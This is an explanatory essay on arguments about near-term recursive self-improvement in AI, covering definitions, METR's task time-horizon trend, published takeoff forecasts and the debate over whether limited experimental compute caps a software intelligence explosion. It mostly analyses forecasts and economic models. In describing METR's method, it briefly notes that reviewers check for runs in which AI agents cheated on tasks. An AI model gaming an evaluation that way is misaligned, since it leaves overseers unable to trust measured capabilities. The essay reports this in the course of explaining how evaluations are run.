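# Compute, data and marketing scepticism about near-term recursive self-improvement in AI

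## What recursive self-improvement means and what sceptics doubt about it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more in building the next ones. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when language models learned to write software, including the software that trains language models. AI companies and many forecasters expect AI to take over most of the research behind new models soon, and think this could sharply speed up progress.

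Sceptics doubt this on several grounds, any one of which can fail while another holds. Some expect a shortage of computer chips, because AI research needs many of them however clever the researcher is. Others expect training data to run out. Still others think that AI companies, which have products to sell and investors to please, overstate how much AI already speeds up their work.

### How companies make a frontier model

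A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of values adjusted step by step during training.

Researchers begin with ideas, such as a new network design or a different mix of data. Most ideas fail, so researchers try them on small models first and test only the successful ones at a larger scale. The computation this takes, such as training twenty small models to compare two designs, is called *experimental compute*. Meanwhile, other staff gather and clean the data. Much of it is text and code written by people, but a growing part is *synthetic data*, which AI models produce. For example, one model writes ten thousand mathematics problems with solutions, a program removes the wrong ones, and the next model learns from the rest.

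The final training run comes next and uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to train a single model. The computation for that run is called *training compute*. Part of the training now consists of practice in *reinforcement learning environments*, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. The model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. A typical environment contains a copy of a program with a known bug, and the model receives the reward when the program passes its tests.

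Running the finished model takes *inference compute*, whether it is answering customers or debugging the company's own training code. Many of the same chips can also run experiments, so a company that uses more copies of the model as AI researchers may have fewer chips left for the experiments they propose.

Better methods get more capability from the same chips. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a method matches last year's model with half the compute.

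*AI research automation* means AI systems doing work in this process that human researchers and engineers used to do. *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how far this has gone at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and engineers can give it a loosely described problem and let it choose the method. When a routine upgrade began to crash training jobs, Claude was given little more than access to the machines and traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting. It also carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people. It is much weaker at choosing goals, and people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust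 and when to abandon a line of work.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, argues that AI is taking over engineering now and will next take over minor experiments and the choice of training settings. He sees no simple route from there to the discoveries that open up new kinds of AI. He and Anthropic mostly agree about what AI does today but disagree about how much the remaining human work matters. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Lambert replies that leading models are so complex that the intuition of a few excellent researchers and the time it takes to run experiments will limit progress.

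Much of the argument depends on a few measures of how far automation has come. *Uplift* is how many times more output a person produces with AI than without it. An engineer who finishes three features in the time that one used to take has an uplift of three. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, its time horizon is two hours. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so an old model that fails every recent test can be compared with a new one for which the old tests are too easy. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

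### From Good to Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that outdoes every human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought such a machine more likely than not before the year 2000, in a passage that Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes. The date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it. "Unquestionably" is too strong, however, because Good's premises don't establish whether further improvements would get easier or harder after the first.

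Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made "recursive self-improvement" a common phrase in the 2000s. He used it in a narrow sense, for an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he distinguished this from the ordinary way technology helps people develop more technology. Farming fed more inventors but didn't change their brains. An AI that finds a better algorithm for storing memories can install it in itself and tackle the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between spending a bond's interest each year, which yields a steady sum, and reinvesting it, which yields compound growth. He expected the process in AI to take weeks or hours.

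Hanson doubted that any single insight could do so much. He argued that cities work well because people have got many details right, and that no theory of cities will suddenly make one city vastly better than the rest. He expected minds to improve in the same gradual way. Present-day sceptics have different evidence, but Lambert makes much the same point in stressing complexity.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later framed the dispute as a question of quantity. He borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies away. In the first human-made chain reaction, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, *k* may be around 2.3. Yudkowsky asked what the corresponding figure is when people or machines reinvest intelligence in making more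 intelligence. He called the possible outcomes a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion, but did not claim to be able to calculate the figure.

### Three meanings of one phrase

The phrase has since spread well beyond these authors, and its meaning has loosened. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked of OpenAI's enthusiasm for the abbreviation, "I think it's their new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's older name for its goal. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects some sixty years of definitions, and METR, the evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, has published a note on the confusion this variety causes.

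In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) includes any contribution AI makes to AI research. This has gone on for years. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. It wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely compounds.

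Lambert and others reserve the phrase for feedback strong enough to cause acceleration. His definition requires a closed loop in which each round yields more than the last and friction does not erode the gains. Some computer scientists add a requirement about what improves. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only where a system improves the mechanism that produces its improvements, since a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself.

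AI can do research autonomously without progress accelerating, though people often treat autonomy and acceleration as the same thing. Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips never grows, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles the amount of research the AI gets done. Suppose also that good ideas become harder to find, so each doubling requires four times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two, because twice the research capacity faces four times the work. The third takes four years and the fourth takes eight, so progress slows even though the research is fully automated.

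If each doubling requires only one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. The times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would take four years in total, though in reality some limit would intervene.

*Returns to research*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measure the difference between the two companies. In the slowing company, efficiency doubles whenever effort quadruples, so returns are one half. In the accelerating company, they are about 1.7. In this example, progress slows when returns are below one and speeds up when they are above one. The accelerating company shows *self-sustaining acceleration*, progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. A *software intelligence explosion*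 is a very fast case that runs on better algorithms alone, such as several years' worth of progress in one year with a fixed stock of chips.

AI research can become autonomous before autonomy makes it faster. Ajeya Cotra, whose terms Cunningham includes, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely keep a field going without people. An AI company that dismissed its staff at that point would be fully autonomous but slower than before. Research could also accelerate while people still choose its direction. For reasons like these, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid RSI as a technical term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and model self-sustaining acceleration directly.

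### What each objection would have to show

The compute objection rests on AI research being an experimental science. AI can supply plenty of ideas and code, but researchers still need chips to test them. Economists describe this using *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. If one per cent more experimental compute brings half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If every idea needs a week on a thousand chips and no amount of thought can shorten that, this elasticity is zero, and a million extra AI researchers only lengthen the queue for chips. Whenever it is below one, the scarcer input limits output, however much the other grows. The objection therefore holds only if AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments and the supply of chips,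 electricity and money grows too slowly to raise that limit in the near term. Anthropic concedes that chip fabrication or the power grid might be the binding constraint, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

The data objection holds that models get their abilities from a large but finite stock of human writing, which they cannot replace by themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists "model collapse" as one obstacle, meaning the loss of variety that occurs when successive models learn from the output of earlier ones. The objection succeeds only if synthetic data and reinforcement learning environments cannot make up for the shortage, and if better algorithms will not learn enough more from each page. The shortage must also affect the skills that self-improvement depends on, such as programming and experiment design. A lack of data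 on medical judgement would matter to hospitals but would not stop a loop that relies on those skills.

The marketing objection is that the companies' reports of acceleration are inflated. The companies choose which figures to publish, they gain when people believe them, and they keep much of the underlying data private. Some figures also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic calls its count of lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. An interest in exaggerating does not prove that the companies exaggerate, so sceptics have to show that independent measurements find a clearly smaller speed-up, or that the published figures have little to do with progress in research.

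If the compute or data objection is right, AI progress will run into a real obstacle. Even completely honest reporting would not relieve a shortage of chips, for example. The marketing objection concerns the evidence for progress. If it is right, outsiders know less than they thought about how fast AI research is moving, though the research might still be accelerating.

All three objections are compatible with RSI happening eventually. In the loose sense it already has, and Lambert writes that "the models are performing self-improvement." He denies that this leads to a fast takeoff, and expects the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight because friction offsets the gains. Most current sceptics who argue from chips, data or marketing similarly think that RSI will not be fast or will not come soon. Evidence that AI already helps with AI research therefore does little to refute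 them. They would be wrong if, within a few years, the feedback became strong enough to overcome the obstacles they point to.

The meaning of "fast" also varies. For Yudkowsky in 2008 it meant weeks or hours. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be far quicker than the roughly fifteen years that Hanson gave at the time for a doubling of the world economy. Someone who doubts that takeoff will be fast can therefore still expect upheaval. Lambert, for example, foresees "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, and thinks that AI able to stand in for most remote workers could arrive without any takeoff.

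## The trend-based case for rapid automation of AI research

People who expect AI to automate AI research soon usually start from the trend that AI systems complete longer and longer tasks. If this continues, they argue, AI systems will handle whole research projects within a few years. They then argue that automated research would speed itself up, because each improvement in software would let the same chips do more research.

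### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend comes mainly from METR, which begins by timing people on tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

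Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. For a model with a two-hour horizon and b equal to one, the curve gives a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

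A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model cannot lengthen its horizon by doing many short tasks in a row, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR wants to capture work like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Research is similar, which is why forecasters care about this measure more than about most benchmarks.

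### From seven months to under four

METR released its first time horizon data in March 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line.

The pace has picked up since. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, but the points fitted a steady exponential slightly less well than before, as one would expect if the pace had changed partway through.

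*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 3.6-month doubling time means tenfold growth each year, compared with a little over threefold at the older seven-month pace.

The doubling time makes a large difference to forecasts. A working month is about 167 hours, which is log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings from the present 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches month-long tasks in nine and a half months, in early September 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes a little over eighteen months, until about June 2028. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, so the faster trend reaches it in the autumn of 2028 and the slower one in mid-2030. Slower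 growth in computing power might lengthen the doubling time further.

Some people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. Their reasoning, as Todd gives it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an agent that can plan a task of several weeks and recover from its mistakes has most of the skills it needs for a task of several months. A reader of Todd's essay objected that people don't work this way, since a junior developer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to plan and guide a million-line project. The objection seems right about people, but it doesn't show that the gap between weeks and months will be as wide for AI.

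### Objections to the extrapolation

A 50% success rate would be poor in an employee, and METR's time horizons are much shorter at a higher standard. Todd gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, as 14 hours at 50% reliability but only one hour at 80%. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon, h, divided by 4^(1/b), so the two grow at the same rate as long as b stays about the same. METR has found very similar trends for both. Requiring 80% reliability therefore delays the projected dates without changing the trend. The fourteenfold gap is 3.8 doublings, which is a delay of about fourteen months at the current pace or more than two years at the old one.

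The delay could be longer for work that needs even greater reliability, such as looking after an expensive training run overnight. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

METR's data suggest that running an agent several times and keeping the successful attempt would only partly overcome its unreliability. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take people between ninety minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would help only with that last group.

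A more serious worry is that METR's headline trend comes from tasks that a program can score. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so AI companies can train directly for them. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress might not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program tests it.

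METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first failure matters because designing tests is part of an AI researcher's job. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Judgement seems to lag behind programming, but how long the lag will last cannot be inferred from the 3.6-month doubling time.

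The measurement itself also has problems. Most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in February, so few remained that the best models could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cited an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added harder tasks, which make the 27-hour figure more credible than it would have been in the spring. But very long tasks are scarce and expensive to time, and this problem gets worse with each doubling of the horizon.

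Two reanalyses suggest that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size in the 27-hour figure would move the arrival of month-long tasks by only about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled contractors did the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

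In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take thirty. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute to a thirty-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked on the chart, but it does not explain the recent speed-up, because the best models had passed thirty minutes by March 2025.

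The most important objection for recursive self-improvement is that research projects differ from even long tasks. METR says its two-hour tasks represent what a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. Experienced researchers draw on months of conversations and failed experiments, and much of their work has no clear specification. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers, although it measures software tasks.

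Results from real work support this objection. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index.

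If OpenAI's hours are comparable with METR's, the 50% horizon on real research tasks is around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured. At the current pace, a tenfold gap would close in a year if the horizon on real work grew as fast as the one on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon on real work grows much more slowly.

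These objections weaken the extrapolation but don't refute it. AI will very probably handle month-long programming tasks with clear goals before the end of 2028, since even the old trend reaches that length by the middle of that year. It is much less clear when AI will be able to run a month-long research project, and the time horizon isn't enough to determine that.

### From automation to acceleration

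In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems learned to do every part of AI research. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Because sceptics often point out that better chips take years to design and manufacture, Eth and Davidson assume that the stock of chips stops growing and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

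Eth and Davidson begin with the size of the automated workforce. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a frontier model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If a copy needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But they estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and guess that the extra researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

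Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, which they call *r* and measure as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. One doubling of software requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Each doubling of software therefore takes

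2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This factor is below one whenever *r* is above one.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing in that case, but software still becomes about thirty times better in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this would roughly match the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, which also relied on more and better chips. So even if sceptics are right that *r* is below one, AI could still improve rapidly for a year.

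To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In the simplest case, algorithms in general, the typical algorithm for large datasets became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, though they warn against putting much trust in that figure. The other estimates come from Epoch AI, which used more careful statistics.

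| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, the closest of these fields to today's frontier models. They add that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI put *r* for language models at least as high. The image recognition estimate has two weaknesses. It ignores differences in researchers' ability, and it is based on the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one.

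They then raise the estimate for two reasons. Better training algorithms combine with other improvements, such as fine-tuning and methods that make models run faster, and this might double *r*. Software research also gives models new abilities, which might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess is between 1 and 4.

Finally, they lower their estimate of *r*, because researchers' computing power grew every year in the period the data cover. Some of the progress that the calculation credits to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. They put *r* at roughly 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 70% as long. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way.

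That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the upward adjustments, which are judgements, not measurements. The correction for fixed chips halves the range. Halving the image recognition estimate of 1.4 without first raising it gives 0.7, at which progress fizzles out. Eth and Davidson have good reasons to think that efficiency figures miss part of the progress, since new abilities have done more than lower costs to make AI useful. But they have little evidence about how large the adjustment should be.

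They also consider training time. If every generation needs months of training, a cycle of the feedback loop can't take only days. They reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, a company could cut its next training run to a third of the length and still train a much larger model. It could also improve existing models through fine-tuning or better tools, without training a new one from scratch. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not to prevent it.

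### What forecasters expect

The best-known forecast that combines the two steps is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of that year. Its authors have since revised their expected dates several times, both earlier and later.

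In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. Progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff they had described for 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Without counting any speed-up from AI itself, they expected slower growth in chips and staff to delay it further.

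Two months later their dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and had reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, the second change alone makes the date about six months earlier, and he based that change on his impression of a new model.

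By August the group was less willing to rely on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and their dates became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI.

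In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, assuming that companies do not deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had a probability below 4% under even their most aggressive model three months earlier.

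Such a large miss is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to trust the model less. The group's other methods, which extrapolate measures such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But those methods overlap, and several depend on self-reports from Anthropic and its staff. The group says METR's assessment influenced its new dates more than any other single factor, so much of the revision depends on one estimate for one company.

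People inside the companies give similar dates. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%.

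METR also ran a pilot survey in August 2025, asking AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) about the acceleration of AI research. The survey is now of limited use for predicting dates, because GPT-5's horizon of just over two hours was near the top of METR's chart at the time.

Forecasters of this kind have also tended to expect too little of AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. OpenAI's target of March 2028 could therefore slip by a few years and still fit the leaders' record. However, these predictions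 were about what AI can do, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well anyone can predict whether automated research will keep accelerating.

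## The compute objection, and whether AI labour can replace experiments

Whether automated research keeps accelerating depends partly on having enough chips to test the AI researchers' ideas. Suppose a company keeps 10,000 chips for experiments, and each idea needs 100 of them for a day. The company can then test 100 ideas a day, so 100 researchers with one idea a day each would keep the chips busy. If a million AI researchers replaced them and worked at the same rate, each day's ideas would take 10,000 days to test, or more than 27 years.

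Writers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, have raised this objection to a software intelligence explosion. They think ideas and experiments are probably complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson's response to the objection, quotes an Epoch AI post according to which the acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". The post acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of how complementary the two are in AI research, and uses a figure from manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7. According to the post, a value that low would end the acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. And since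 good ideas become harder to find, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow once the company's experiments were as efficient as they could be.

### The formula behind the objection

Economists describe such bottlenecks with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, L is research labour, both human and artificial, and K is experimental compute. All three start at 1, so L = 10 means ten times today's labour. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute at the start, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ), so the factory figure of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

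When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. If K stays at 1, Y therefore approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ), which depends only on the compute term. If *a* is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Software progress can then never be more than 32 times as fast as at the start, however many AI researchers the company adds and however clever they are. If ρ is −0.4, the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

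| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Davidson puts economists' estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies a ceiling between about 2 and 100. Progress could still be fast under a low ceiling. At 5.7 times the present speed, software would improve in one year by nearly as much as it now does in six. But a company would need an enormous AI workforce to get close to that speed, and it couldn't stay there long if ideas kept getting harder to find.

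The ceiling also depends on *a*, which Davidson sets at 0.5 for simplicity. If markets are competitive, the share of its research budget that a company spends on compute should show how much compute matters to its research. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that share from OpenAI's 2024 budget. Research compute of $1 billion and salaries of $700 million give 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a wider range of research costs, gives about 75%. They settle on roughly two-thirds, which puts *a* at one-third and lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4. So even a fairly mild bottleneck could be serious if compute already matters more than labour.

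### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks manufacturing figures overstate the compute bottleneck. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. Davidson borrows the economist Chad Jones's explanation that a factory that hires a thousand extra workers tomorrow has too few machines for them, but in ten years it can find a production method that uses them well. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because an AI company would need experiments to find out which new ways of working produce reliable results.

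His more important replies are that AI researchers could get more from a fixed stock of chips by choosing experiments better, designing them better and stopping them as soon as the result was clear. If one idea in twenty works, and AI researchers could spot three-quarters of the failures in advance, the same chips would yield about three and a half times as many successes. Spotting all the failures would yield twenty times as many.

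Smaller tests could save more. If a model a tenth of the usual size reliably shows whether an idea works, the company can test ten times as many ideas. Combined with three and a half times as many successes per test, that would yield 35 times as many discoveries. Davidson points out that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment, which is one reason to doubt that estimates of ρ from manufacturing apply to AI.

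Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Davidson thinks this undermines the whole objection, because the number of experiments grows along with the AI workforce even if the number of chips does not.

A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. If each one takes 1% of a company's chips, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms become. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments aren't the only ones that count,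 but weaker evidence that they don't matter a good deal, since growth in the number of researchers and in compute for smaller experiments could have made up for the loss.

Davidson adds that the economic estimates cover only changes in the number of workers, while AI systems doing research might also become cleverer and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but few people who have worked in research would say that ability hardly matters. He also thinks a company needs only one way to improve AI that isn't limited by chips. Improving the software around an existing model, for example, might need few large experiments.

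Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds the lower ceilings implausible. He thinks that if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company tomorrow, progress would surely become more than ten times as fast, and probably more than thirty. This is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He also says that values of ρ within his range make little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This understates the difference, because in the table, research with a thousand times the labour is already only a third as fast at −0.2 as at 0.

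The history of AI raises another difficulty for the objection. Compute for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-million-fold since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current boom in neural networks, while the workforce at the frontier has grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If ρ is −0.4 and labour and compute matter equally today, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that 1% more researchers would have sped up progress by only 0.01–0.02%. If the two mattered equally in 2012 instead, labour must be the scarce input now, and a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress several hundred times as fast.

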